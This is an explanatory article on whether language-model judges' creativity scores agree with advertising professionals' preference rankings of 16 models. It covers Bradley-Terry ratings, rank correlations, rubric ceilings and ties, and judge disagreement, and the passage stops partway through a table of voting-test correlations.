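# Do creativity scores from language-model judges match human preference rankings of models, and what do low rank correlations mean?

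## Human preference rankings, model judges and rank correlation

A creativity benchmark is a fixed set of open-ended tasks, such as inventing uses for a household object or writing a short story, on which researchers compare language models. These tasks have no answer key, so researchers need another way to judge the output. One method is to show people two models' answers side by side and ask which they prefer. Researchers combine many such choices into a human preference ranking, which orders the models from most to least preferred. A cheaper method is to use a model judge (often called "LLM-as-judge"), which is a language model prompted to score or compare outputs. Many benchmarks have a model judge score each output for originality, flexibility and elaboration, three qualities from the psychology of creativity, and then rank the models by their average scores. The two methods can give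 different rankings. *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025) compared them for 16 models, with marketing professionals as the human raters, and found agreement ranging from practically none to moderate, depending on the judge and the task.

### Why benchmark makers use model judges

Researchers usually use model judges instead of people because they are cheaper and faster. For *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) collected about 1.5 million scores by having 48 automatic judges score 63 systems' answers to 500 instructions. One person spending a minute on each score would need roughly twelve years of full-time work to produce as many.

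Repeatability is another attraction of model judges. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judge models each compare about 500 pairs of answers three times. Depending on the judge, all three verdicts were identical for 81% to 100% of the pairs. A human panel is much harder to rerun because next year's raters will be different people, or the same people in a different mood.

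None of this makes the judge right, because a judge can repeat the same mistake every time. A judge can soundly replace human raters only if it leads to the conclusion they would have reached, and benchmark makers often assume this without checking. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) describes the common practice as treating judges "as perfectly accurate". The error bars on a leaderboard then account for luck in which questions were sampled, but not for the chance that the judge is wrong.

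Researchers can check a judge by having people rate some of the same material and comparing the results. Bavaresco (2025) recommends doing this for each new task before using a judge on it. It is less clear how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, found no standard procedure for deciding when a model may replace human annotators, and proposed a statistical test that needs only a modest set of human-annotated examples. A natural standard is how well people agree with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) applied this standard to 54 judges. Thirty-six reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those also passed a comparison based on Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two raters give the same verdict beyond what chance would produce. Correlation alone is too lenient here because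 a judge that always scores one point higher than people do correlates with them perfectly but never gives the same score.

### From votes to a ranking

In pairwise voting, a rater sees one prompt and two responses, with the models' names hidden and the left-right order shuffled, and picks the better response. The best-known collection of such votes comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type their own prompts and vote on the answers of two anonymous models. Raters who vote this way don't need to share a rating scale, because two people who disagree about what deserves a 4 out of 5 may still agree about which of two slogans is better.

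Counting wins is not quite enough to rank the models, since one model may have met mostly weak opponents. The standard solution is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model i a single strength, θ_i, and assumes that the difference between two strengths fixes the odds between them:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − θ_j)))

Two equally strong models have a strength difference of 0, and each wins half the time. If the difference is 0.45, exp(−0.45) is about 0.64, so the stronger model's win probability is 1 / 1.64, or about 0.61. The top and bottom models in the marketing study differ by this much, so Bradley-Terry implies that people would choose the bottom model's answer over the top model's almost four times in ten. A difference of 1 gives a win probability of 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Win probabilities depend only on differences, so adding the same number to every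 strength doesn't change them.

Software estimates the strengths by finding the values that make the recorded votes most probable. With two models, this is easy to do by hand. If one wins 61 votes out of 100, the best estimate of the gap is ln(61/39), or about 0.45. With more models, votes on one pair also affect the estimates for other pairs. If A leads B by 0.45 and B leads C by 0.45, then A leads C by 0.90, and the formula predicts that A will beat C 71% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two.

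Leaderboards usually rescale the strengths to resemble chess ratings. On the scale in *RSI Arena* (2026), a 100-point gap corresponds to a 64% win probability, so a difference of 0.45 in θ would appear as about 78 points. Chess federations compute ratings differently, using the Elo system, which updates them game by game. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) reports that Chatbot Arena switched from Elo to Bradley-Terry because Elo scores depended heavily on the order in which votes arrived.

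A single score per model does not always predict how people will vote between two models. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) analyzed 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes and found that votes between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as their Bradley-Terry scores implied. But correcting for this hardly changed the order of the leaderboard, so the flaw matters more for predicted win rates than for rankings.

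A model judge can also vote on pairs, and the same formula then turns its votes into a ranking. Alternatively, it can score each response separately, say from 1 to 5, and each model then gets the average of its scores. Creativity benchmarks that score originality, flexibility and elaboration generally use the second method.

### Creativity and its four dimensions

Most psychologists who define creativity say a creative product must be both new and valuable in some way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Creativity* (2023) calls this "the standard definition". Different authors describe this value as usefulness, effectiveness, or appropriateness to the task. The definition requires value because novelty alone is easy to achieve. A random string of letters may never have existed before, and Kant remarked that there can be "original nonsense".

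Philosophers have disputed the second requirement. An ingenious way to defraud investors seems creative without being good, and a common reply is that the product need only be good of its kind, or effective for its purpose. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird reject even this weaker requirement, arguing that an elaborate torture device may still be creative if it kills its victims too quickly to work as one. A benchmark can't easily drop the requirement, though, because gibberish would then score highest. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) applies it to a task in which models list words in response to a cue word. A model's novelty score rises with the distance in meaning between the listed words, but counts only if those words are sufficiently related to the cue.

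The dimensions that model judges score have a separate origin. J. P. Guilford, whose presidential address to the American Psychological Association helped start modern creativity research, distinguished convergent thinking from divergent thinking, the production of many different solutions to one problem. Ellis Paul Torrance built on Guilford's work in the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which ask, for instance, for unusual uses of a tin can. The tests have four classic measures:

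- Fluency is the number of distinct, relevant ideas in a response.
- Flexibility is the number of different categories or perspectives those ideas cover.
- Originality is how unusual the ideas are compared with common answers.
- Elaboration is how detailed and developed they are.

Suppose someone suggests that a brick could be used as a doorstop, a paperweight or a bookend, or ground into powder for red pigment. These ideas score 4 for fluency but only 2 for flexibility, because the first three all use the brick as a weight. The pigment is probably the only original idea, and a sentence on how to grind and bind it would raise the elaboration score.

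The words don't always have these meanings. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) defines fluency partly as linguistic smoothness, and a response with only one idea could still read very smoothly.

Torrance made the tests for people, originally schoolchildren, and what the scores mean depends partly on the testing conditions. In the version that *The interplay of ADHD characteristics and executive functioning* describes, participants have between five and ten minutes for each written task, originality means the infrequency of a response, and trained, certified raters score the responses. Producing thirty ideas in that time is difficult for a person, but a language model can produce thirty or three hundred on request, so *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) does not use fluency as a core measure. It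 also criticizes elaboration as a measure, because anyone can raise the score by prompting the model for a longer answer. Even for people, the tests are narrower than their name suggests, since *Development and validation of the creative personality and thinking styles scale* treats divergent thinking as one aspect of creative potential and not as a full measure of creativity.

### Comparing two rankings

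Suppose that people and a model judge have each ranked five models.

| Model | Human rank | Judge rank | Difference (d) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Spearman's rho starts from the differences in rank. For n models without ties it is

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 8 and n is 5, so rho = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Two unrelated orders give 0 on average, but a particular pair can give a value well above or below 0, which is why researchers also report significance and confidence intervals. *Discourse Structure in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2017) notes that the shortcut formula requires ranks without ties. Average marks on a five-point scale can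 easily tie. Each tied model then gets the average of the tied ranks, and rho is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two columns of ranks.

Kendall's tau works with pairs of models instead. Five models make ten pairs. The judge and the people order seven of them the same way and three differently (A and B, C and D, C and E), so tau = (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. The share of pairs ordered alike is (1 + tau)/2, here 70%. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) call this share "decision accuracy" in *Signal and Noise* and point out that it is tau on a different scale. It is probably the more useful number for someone choosing between two models, because it is how often the judge picks the model people prefer. When tau is 0, the judge does so half the time, the same as a coin flip.

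Rho and tau usually differ on the same data, so a rho of 0.6 and a tau of 0.4 may describe the same agreement. Rho also falls more than tau when a model is far out of place. If the judge had ranked the models B, C, D, A, E, it would again have reversed three pairs and tau would still be 0.4, but rho would drop from 0.6 to 0.4 because A has fallen three places. Neither coefficient reflects how far apart the models are. Reversing two neighbours that people can barely tell apart lowers each coefficient as much as reversing two neighbours with a wide gap between them.

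### Agreement about models and agreement about texts

A judge can agree with people about which models are better (model-level agreement) or about which individual texts are better (text-level agreement). A developer using a judge to choose a model for a product needs model-level agreement, while someone using one to pick the best of twenty slogans by the same model needs text-level agreement.

*Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) describes how to calculate correlations between human and judge scores. Table X holds the human scores and table Y holds the judge's scores, each with one row for each of n prompts and one column for each model. C stands for any correlation coefficient.

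Text level: (1/n) × sum over prompts i of C(X_i, Y_i)

Model level: C(average of X over prompts, average of Y over prompts)

Text-level analysis computes correlations across individual texts and then averages those correlations. Model-level analysis averages each model's scores before computing a correlation, so much of the disagreement about single texts can cancel out.

The two can differ widely. For example, people and a judge might each compare models X and Y on 100 prompts, choosing one response per prompt.

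| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People and judge both choose X | 36 | 47 |
| People and judge both choose Y | 16 | 49 |
| People choose X, judge chooses Y | 24 | 4 |
| People choose Y, judge chooses X | 24 | 0 |
| Same choice | 52% | 96% |
| Human result | X wins 60–40 | X wins 51–49 |
| Judge's result | X wins 60–40 | Y wins 53–47 |

On individual prompts, Judge 1 agrees with people no more often than chance. Two raters who each chose X on a random 60% of prompts would also agree 52% of the time, so Cohen's kappa is 0. But its errors favour X and Y equally, so it ranks the models correctly. Judge 2 almost always agrees with people, with a kappa of 0.92, but all four of its errors favour Y. Since people find X and Y nearly equal, four errors are enough to reverse the order. If all the models in a benchmark were this close, slight biases towards a few of them could reorder the whole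 ranking.

Gera and colleagues also explain, in general terms, that a ranking depends on how the judge's errors are distributed across systems, which an error count doesn't show. A judge that unduly favours one system will misplace it even if it rarely errs on the others.

Automatic scores often agree closely with human judgments of whole models but poorly with human judgments of individual texts. Machine translation researchers have long known this from BLEU, a metric that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) cites correlations with human scores above 0.9 for whole systems and below 0.5 for single segments, and *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) reports the same tendency for other automatic metrics. Model judges can also show this pattern. In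 Han and Kim's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a kappa of only 0.27 with the votes of Chatbot Arena users, but its ranking of nine models had a tau of 0.89 with theirs, which means that it reversed just 2 of the 36 pairs. The low kappa is probably due in part to comparing each verdict with only one user's vote. Averaging doesn't bring every judge's ranking close to the users', though. On the same material, GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.05 and a tau of 0.17.

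Clear real cases of the opposite pattern are harder to find. Shimorina (2018), in *Human vs Automatic Metrics*, used BLEU and two similar metrics to score nine systems that turn database entries into sentences. For single sentences, every correlation between a metric and human ratings was statistically significant, with rho between 0.49 and 0.73, but for whole systems only one was. This difference may reflect sample size rather than a reversal of the BLEU result, because a correlation of the same size is much easier to detect across many sentences than across nine systems.

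## How a model judge scores originality, flexibility and elaboration

Besides collecting votes on marketing ideas, Bhat and colleagues gave the same 16 models 80 prompts adapted from conventional creativity tests. Model judges scored the answers, and the researchers then compared those scores with the professionals' ranking. The prompts form four tasks of 20:

- Task I asks for as many ideas as possible, for example uses for a bicycle inner tube.
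- Task II asks what would follow from a strange premise, such as rain falling upwards.
- Task III asks for a short story or another piece of fiction.
- Task IV asks for a practical solution, such as a way to keep food fresh on a camping trip without refrigeration.

GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the answers as judges. The paper's main results use GPT-4o's scores, and its appendix lists the scores from all three.

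### How one response gets its scores

The judge receives the question, a single response and a rubric, and returns four whole numbers from 1 to 5. In shortened form, the rubric is:

| Score | Fluency | Flexibility | Originality | Elaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 ideas | 1 perspective | Ideas anyone would have | No detailed explanation |
| 2 | 3–4 ideas | 2 perspectives | Common ideas, slightly changed | Basic explanation |
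| 3 | 5–6 ideas | 3 perspectives | Somewhat unusual | Some detail |
| 4 | 7–8 ideas | 4 perspectives | Novel and original | Detailed and well developed |
| 5 | 9 or more ideas | 5 or more perspectives | Extremely unusual and innovative | Very detailed and complex |

Suppose a model answers the inner-tube question with twelve one-line uses. Five tie things down, two are exercise bands, three are accessories such as belts, and two hold up garden plants. Twelve ideas earn a 5 for fluency. Flexibility is 4 if the judge counts four categories, but a judge that groups the plant supports with tying things down will count three. Originality may fall between "somewhat unusual" and "novel". The prompt tells the judge to choose the lower rating when unsure, so the response gets a 3. Elaboration is 1 because none of the uses has an explanation.

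Fluency and flexibility are therefore counts with an upper limit, while originality and elaboration are overall impressions. The flexibility count is still partly subjective, because the rubric doesn't define a perspective or explain how finely to divide them. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Analysis-Judging*, had GPT-5.4 and three other recent models score 200 attempts at a six-step problem-solving exercise that human experts had also scored. They measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. In the step that asks for solutions, agreement with the experts was 0.71 for fluency but only about 0.3 for flexibility, no better than for originality or elaboration.

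The originality score also differs from originality in the Torrance tests, where an idea is original if few other test-takers give it. The judge scores one response at a time, so it has to estimate how common an idea is. If all 16 models proposed the same clever use for an inner tube, the judge could rate it as novel 16 times. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) instead has the judge compare each response with ten ordinary answers by the same model to the same prompt, and novelty means distance from those answers. This definition is more precise, but an idea can differ from one model's usual answers and still be common among people.

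The judge scores all four dimensions every time, but each task uses only the dimensions it was designed to test. Task I uses fluency, flexibility and originality, and Task II uses flexibility, originality and elaboration. Task III uses originality and elaboration, and Task IV uses only originality.

### How 20 scores become a model's mean

A model's score on a dimension is its average over the task's 20 prompts. Every mean in the appendix is a multiple of 0.05, as it would be with one response and one whole-number rating per prompt. Readers can often work out the individual ratings from the mean and standard deviation. On Task I, GPT-4o gave OpenAI's o3 the highest originality score, with a mean of 4.35 and a standard deviation of 0.49, which only thirteen 4s and seven 5s would produce. DeepSeek Reasoner came second with a mean of 4.05 and a standard deviation of 0.22, so it must have received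 nineteen 4s and one 5. The gap of 0.30 between them is due to o3 receiving six more 5s.

Twenty prompts are a small sample, and a different twenty would give somewhat different means. The standard error (the standard deviation divided by the square root of 20) estimates how much the means would vary. For GPT-4o's mean originality scores, it ranges from about 0.05 to 0.17, depending on the model and task.

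Many models in the middle of the ranking score so close together that their order depends partly on which prompts the researchers chose. On Task I, nine of the 16 models have originality means between 3.70 and 4.05. GPT-4.5 Preview, at 3.85, leads Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.15, but the standard error of this difference is about 0.13 if the two models' errors are independent, so another set of prompts could easily reverse them. The difference between the extremes is far larger than chance would explain, with GPT-3.5 Turbo's mean of 2.95 falling 1.40 below o3's.

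### Ceilings and ties

Some of the scores contain almost no information about which model is better. On Task I, GPT-4o gave all 320 responses a 5 for fluency. The prompts ask for as many ideas as possible, but nine are enough for the top score, so longer lists score no higher. Spearman's rho can't be calculated for fluency because every model has the same score. Flexibility is nearly as uninformative, with eight models at exactly 5.00 and none below 4.40. On Task I, Bhat and colleagues compare only originality with the human ranking.

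Elaboration has a similar problem on Task III. GPT-4o gives five models a perfect 5.00 and two more 4.95. Gemini's scores for the same stories cluster one point lower. Six models score exactly 4.00, with no variation across the 20 prompts, and only o3 and DeepSeek Reasoner score higher. A judge's ceiling may therefore be below the top of the scale in practice.

The Claude judge's originality scores on Task I are the clearest case. Seven models tie at 4.00 with a standard deviation of zero, which means that Claude gave a 4 to all 140 of their responses. These models share places 4 to 10, so a rank correlation treats each of them as seventh. Their standard errors are also zero, but this reflects a scale too coarse to register any differences, not perfect precision. The rule about choosing the lower rating may contribute to the ties, because a 5 requires "extremely unique" ideas and a good list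 that falls between 4 and 5 will get a 4. GPT-4o's means for the same seven models range from 3.70 to 3.95, which gives them some order, though the gaps are small compared with the standard errors.

Bunched scores are common in other studies too. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, found that judges given scoring criteria for novelty rarely used 1 or 2 on a five-point scale, and sometimes gave nearly every sample the same score. In one test, several models rated the scientific contribution of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference from 1 to 4. The researchers sorted the papers into 28 groups, half of them accepted papers and half rejected. Claude 3 Haiku's average was exactly 4.00 in 27 of the groups, while the human reviewers' averages ranged from 1.83 to 3.80.

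### How far two judges can differ on one model

Ties hide differences between models, but judges can also disagree sharply about a single model while agreeing about most others, as they do for flexibility on Task II. The table shows six of the 16 models, with each model's place in brackets.

| Model | GPT-4o | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 4.70 (1) | 1.65 (11) | 4.55 (1) |
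| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 4.50 (joint 2) | 4.75 (1) | 4.30 (2) |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 4.50 (joint 2) | 4.70 (2) | 4.15 (3) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 4.30 (4) | 2.80 (3) | 3.70 (4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.25 (5) | 2.00 (joint 7) | 2.70 (5) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.60 (16) | 1.20 (16) | 1.30 (16) |

Qwen3 ranks first when GPT-4o is the judge and eleventh when Claude is. The means and standard deviations imply that GPT-4o gave it fifteen 5s, four 4s and one 3, while Claude gave it at least thirteen 1s. So on at least eight of the 20 prompts, GPT-4o counted five or more perspectives in a response where Claude counted only one.

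Claude gave Qwen3 mean flexibility scores of 4.70 on Task III and 4.65 on Task IV, so it did not score the model low on everything. It also was not strict with every model on Task II, where it gave the two LLaMA models slightly higher scores than GPT-4o did. Claude may have scored Qwen3 low on Task II because it treated each answer as a single developed scenario, while the other judges counted the consequences separately. That would fit its fluency score for Qwen3, which was 1.50 compared with GPT-4o's 4.85. An error in processing the responses could also explain the low scores. The judges had to return only numbers under the rubric prompt, so there are no written reasons to show which explanation, if either, is right.

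Despite this, GPT-4o's and Claude's rankings of the 16 models have a Spearman correlation of 0.80. The paper doesn't report this figure, but it can be calculated from the two tables. The squared rank differences add up to 137.5, and Qwen3's ten-place drop accounts for 100 of that. Without Qwen3, the correlation would be 0.95. GPT-4o's and Gemini's rankings have a correlation of 0.99 with Qwen3 included.

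Bhat and colleagues describe the three judges' orderings as broadly similar, and for most models they are. But a developer looking for the most flexible model would choose Qwen3 based on two judges' scores and rule it out based on the third's. Judges whose scores correlate highly can still disagree about a particular model.

Newer judges also disagree about novelty. In *One Model, Many Modes*, five judges, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, scored 950 responses from one small model on the same five-point rubric. All five gave the same novelty score to only 8% of the responses. Much of the disagreement arose because some judges scored more harshly than others. Their rankings of the 95 prompts by the average novelty of the responses were similar, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.94 for every pair of judges.

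The judges agreed less on diversity, meaning how much ten answers to one prompt differ. Gemini 3 Flash scored it between 0.62 and 1.16 points higher, on average, than each of the other judges, and its scores correlated with theirs at only 0.36 to 0.44. Benchmark designers can correct for a judge that scores every model high, but an error that affects one model, as with Qwen3, is harder to correct because it looks like a real difference between models.

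### Whether lists and long answers score higher

Counting perspectives favours broad answers over deep ones. One Task II prompt asks how history would change if every tree held a library of the events it had witnessed. A response that spends 300 words on trees as witnesses in court should get a 1 for flexibility. One that gives a sentence each to courts, logging, tourism, religion and farming should get a 5, even if none of its ideas is interesting. The first may score higher on elaboration, but this doesn't offset its low flexibility score, because Bhat and colleagues compare each dimension with the human ranking separately.

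It is also hard to separate the number of perspectives from the number of ideas. Task II isn't meant to test fluency, but the judges scored it anyway, and GPT-4o's fluency and flexibility rankings of the 16 models correlate at 0.97, so leaving fluency out makes little difference. Originality is more distinct, as its ranking correlates with the flexibility ranking at 0.78, and Mistral Large is sixth on flexibility but fifteenth on originality. Some overlap is normal in tests of divergent thinking. According to *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025), fluency tends to correlate strongly with originality.

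But a longer list doesn't always cover more categories. *LLM Discussion* (2024) tested a system in which several models discuss a task before answering, with and without an instruction to give as many answers as possible. On one task, the instruction raised the average number of ideas from 16.9 to 22.1, but flexibility stayed at 11.1, probably because the extra ideas fell into categories the list already covered. On the rubric in Bhat and colleagues' study, five perspectives are enough for the top flexibility score, so any answer with a handful of different ideas is likely to score well, however long the list is.

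Elaboration is more directly connected with length, since adding detail takes words. *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models* (2025) used word count as its measure of elaboration. Bhat and colleagues don't report the length of the responses, so we can't tell from their tables how much length affected the scores. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues examined the correlation between the length of an action plan and the judge's score for its level of detail. The correlation was stronger when they asked the judge to reason step by step, and it fell by about 6% when one model first extracted evidence from the plan and another scored only that evidence. Part of the correlation is surely legitimate, because a longer plan is often more detailed.

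Some benchmark designers try to remove the advantage of length by changing the judge's instructions. The rubric in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) uses the same four dimensions but includes an instruction to score the quality of the ideas, not the length of the response. *CreativityPrism* (2025) has the judge summarise a long answer and group similar ideas before scoring, so fifteen ideas that fall into six groups count as six. This prevents a model from gaining fluency points by repeating an idea in different words, although the result again depends on how finely the judge divides the ideas.

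### Changing the wording and repeating the judgment

A judge's score can also change with the wording of the prompt, or when the same prompt is run again. Lu and colleagues tested judges on pairs of datasets that humans had labelled as more or less creative. These included 150 film plots by people and 150 by language models, unconventional and conventional solutions to practical problems, and the introductions of accepted and rejected research papers. The labels are imperfect, but annotators who compared 100 pairs of plots chose the human-written plot as more creative 88 times.

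In one experiment, the researchers changed the wording of a question from whether each practical solution was "conventional" to whether it was "unconventional". A consistent judge would reverse its answers, but about 20% of the judgments contradicted each other, so the assessment of a solution sometimes depended on which word the question used.

In another test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged 20 of the practical problems three times with the same prompt. All three judgments agreed in only 40% of cases, and more than half of those consistent judgments were wrong. With 20 cases, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. If each judgment was a choice between two answers, 40% agreement over three runs would mean that any two runs contradict each other about 40% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the result from Lu and colleagues, who found half that rate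 after changing the wording. Some of the contradictions they attribute to wording may be ordinary variation between runs.

The judges in Han and Kim's study were less erratic and usually repeated their verdicts, but they were newer models, and judges may be more consistent when choosing between two answers than when assessing one alone. *JudgeSense* (2026) also cites an opposing argument that much of the prompt sensitivity reported in language models comes from crude scoring methods, such as rigid matching against an answer key, and that using model judges reduces it. But this argument is about the models being tested and leaves open how sensitive the judge itself is.

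Random variation between runs partly averages out over a task's 20 prompts, and the standard errors already include some of it. Rewording the judge's instructions can change the order of the models, however many prompts are used, if it affects some models' scores more than others. For instance, new wording might make the judge stricter about how it counts the ideas in continuous prose.

Lu and colleagues also found that judges had trouble telling creative work from uncreative work. When four judges classified 60 plots, their accuracy ranged from 0.52 to 0.57, where guessing would give 0.50. The low accuracy may be partly due to how the researchers turned scores into verdicts. In a test on all 300 plots, they counted a plot as creative only if the judge gave it at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality. Only three plots passed, all written by people, so accuracy was 0.51. But the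 judge still scored the human plots higher on average, at 2.69 compared with 2.02 for the machine-written ones. A benchmark that ranks models by their mean scores would preserve this difference. On the research papers, the averages were almost the same, at 2.84 for accepted papers and 2.85 for rejected ones.

The results above come from the best prompt that Lu and colleagues tried, which had the judge write an analysis and then score several aspects separately. Adding one or two examples of creative and uncreative work to the prompt did not help. Bhat and colleagues' rubric also separates its dimensions, but the judge could not write an analysis, and it is uncertain whether writing one would have improved the scores much. In Wang and colleagues' study, average agreement with human experts was 0.24 when judges scored directly and 0.22 when they reasoned step by step. It rose to 0.64 when one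 model extracted the evidence for each dimension and a second model scored that evidence without seeing the original response.

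## Judge scores compared with rankings by advertising professionals

Bhat and colleagues compared model judges with advertising professionals in two tests. In the scoring test, the judge and the professionals read different texts. GPT-4o scored 16 models' responses to the 80 creativity-test prompts, while the professionals ranked the same models on marketing ideas. The seven correlations between the scores and the professionals' ranking were between −0.10 and 0.33. In the voting test, three model judges voted on the same pairs of marketing ideas as the professionals. The 27 correlations between the judges' and professionals' rankings were between 0.04 and 0.63.

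### How the professionals voted

All three authors work for Springboards, a company that sells an AI platform to advertisers. Seven industry bodies, including the American Association of Advertising Agencies, invited their members to take part, and 678 people did. Strategists and planners were the largest group, and most participants were in the United States, the United Kingdom or Australia. A few did not work in the industry, but leaving out their votes hardly changed the ranking. Voting lasted four weeks from June 10, 2025, according to Springboards' press release *World's first LLM benchmark for creativity finds AI tools are more similar* (2025).

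Each vote concerned one of 100 brands, such as Nike, IKEA or UNICEF, and one of three kinds of brief:

- An Insight is a surprising observation, in under 10 words, that the brand could build a campaign around.
- An Idea is a campaign concept of under 50 words that would work in any channel.
- A Wild Idea is an unconventional concept of under 50 words that no traditional agency would dare to present.

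The models had to answer in one sentence, without explaining or justifying the idea. Each voter saw the brand, the brief and two answers in random order, with the models' names hidden, and could pick either answer, call them too similar, or skip the pair. Voters had no rubric or definition of creativity. They picked the answer they would choose in a real review, so their votes could reflect how well an idea suits the brand as much as how original it is.

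The 11,012 votes come to about 16 per person. If the models were paired evenly, each appeared in about 1,380 pairs and was compared with each of the other 15 about 92 times.

DeepSeek Chat came first with a Bradley-Terry score of 0.18, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek Reasoner. GPT-3.5 Turbo came last with −0.27. The 15 gaps between adjacent models average 0.03, a difference at which the higher-ranked model would be expected to win about 51% of votes against the one below it. A judge therefore has to reproduce a ranking in which most adjacent models are nearly tied.

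The order also depended on the brief and on who was voting. Claude 3.7 Sonnet led on Wild Ideas but was relatively weak on Insights, where GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 Preview and DeepSeek Chat scored highest. Australian and British voters tended to prefer DeepSeek Chat, while Americans favoured OpenAI's o3, which ranked lower in the other two countries. Bhat and colleagues warn that rankings within subgroups may be unstable, because most models won between 45% and 55% of their votes against any given opponent. But if the national difference is real, a judge that puts o3 first could match American preferences and still be marked wrong when compared with the overall ranking.

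The researchers measured the variety of each model's answers separately, because a vote between two single answers can't show whether a model repeats itself. They had each model answer every brief for every brand ten times, converted each answer into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), and calculated the average distance between the ten embeddings. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the most varied answers, while Grok 3 Beta and the two LLaMA models gave the least varied.

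The professionals did not reliably prefer models with more varied answers. On Ideas, they ranked LLaMA 3.1 405B third, although it was one of the most repetitive models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro near the bottom. Choosing a model for this brief by an automatic measure of variety would give a different result from choosing by a human vote on single answers.

### The scoring test

The table gives the Spearman correlation between GPT-4o's mean scores and the professionals' ranking. An empty cell means the researchers didn't report a correlation.

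| Task | Originality | Flexibility | Elaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: Uses and improvements | 0.328 | | |
| II: Strange premises | 0.125 | −0.077 | 0.002 |
| III: Short fiction | 0.199 | | −0.099 |
| IV: Practical solutions | 0.323 | | |

Originality scores correlated most strongly with the professionals' preferences, with an average correlation of 0.24 over the four tasks. Flexibility and elaboration scores had practically no relationship with those preferences. Even the highest correlation is modest, and with only 16 models it is not statistically significant.

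To illustrate these correlations, the table shows how the professionals' top three models and their last choice rank by GPT-4o's originality scores.

| Model | Professionals | Task I | Task II | Task III | Task IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 | 9 | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | 10 | 9 | 10 | joint 3 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 3 | 2 | 1 | joint 2 | joint 3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

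On three of the four tasks, o3 had the highest originality score, but it was near the middle of the professionals' ranking. DeepSeek Chat, the professionals' favourite, did not have the highest originality score on any task. DeepSeek Reasoner did well on both measures.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers included as a historical baseline, strongly affects the originality correlations. It is last in every column, so removing it keeps the other models in the same order but takes away the clearest case of agreement. Without it, the correlations fall from about 0.33 to 0.18 for Tasks I and IV, from 0.20 to 0.03 for Task III, and from 0.13 to −0.06 for Task II. The paper doesn't report the lower figures, but they follow from its correlations and score tables. Much of the agreement about originality therefore comes from one old model that few people would still consider using, and little remains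 among the other 15.

Bhat and colleagues report these correlations only for GPT-4o, not for the other two judges.

### The voting test

In the voting test, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash each judged all 11,012 pairs under three different sets of instructions:

- "Creative Strategist" asks for the idea that is more unique, unexpected and unforgettable.
- "Surprising Ideas" asks how original and unexpected the idea is.
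- "EQ Benchmark" lists eight criteria adapted from a creative-writing benchmark, including writing quality, coherence of plot, and atmosphere.

With all three, the judge also saw the brand and the brief. The final question was which response better answered the brief, and the judge could reply only "X", "Y" or "Tie".

Model judges sometimes favour an answer because of its position, so each judge saw every pair twice, once in each order. An answer won if the judge chose it in both orders. Otherwise, the pair counted as a tie.

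This stops a preference for one position from producing wins, but it also discards information. If a judge slightly prefers A but has a stronger preference for the first position, the result is a tie instead of a vote for A. A judge that always chose the first answer would produce only ties, and so no ranking. Bhat and colleagues don't report how many pairs ended in ties, so we can't tell how many of the 11,012 pairs helped to rank the models. The professionals voted on each pair only once, but the order was random, so any preference for one side should roughly cancel out over many votes.

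For each kind of brief, the researchers fitted one Bradley-Terry model to the professionals' votes and another to each judge's votes, then calculated Spearman's rho between the two rankings. Three judges, three sets of instructions and three kinds of brief give 27 correlations.

| Brief | Instructions | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insights | Creative Strategist | 0.309 | 0.168 | 0.129 |
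| Insights | Surprising Ideas | 0.321 | 0.218 | 0.041 |
| Insights | EQ Benchmark | 0.329 | 0.521 | 0.144 |
| Ideas | Creative Strategist | 0.482 | 0.432 | 0.321 |
| Ideas | Surprising Ideas | 0.359 | 0.326 | 0.247 |
| Ideas | EQ Benchmark | 0.238 | 0.353 | 0.241 |
| Wild Ideas | Creative Strategist | 0.597 | 0.409 | 0.338 |
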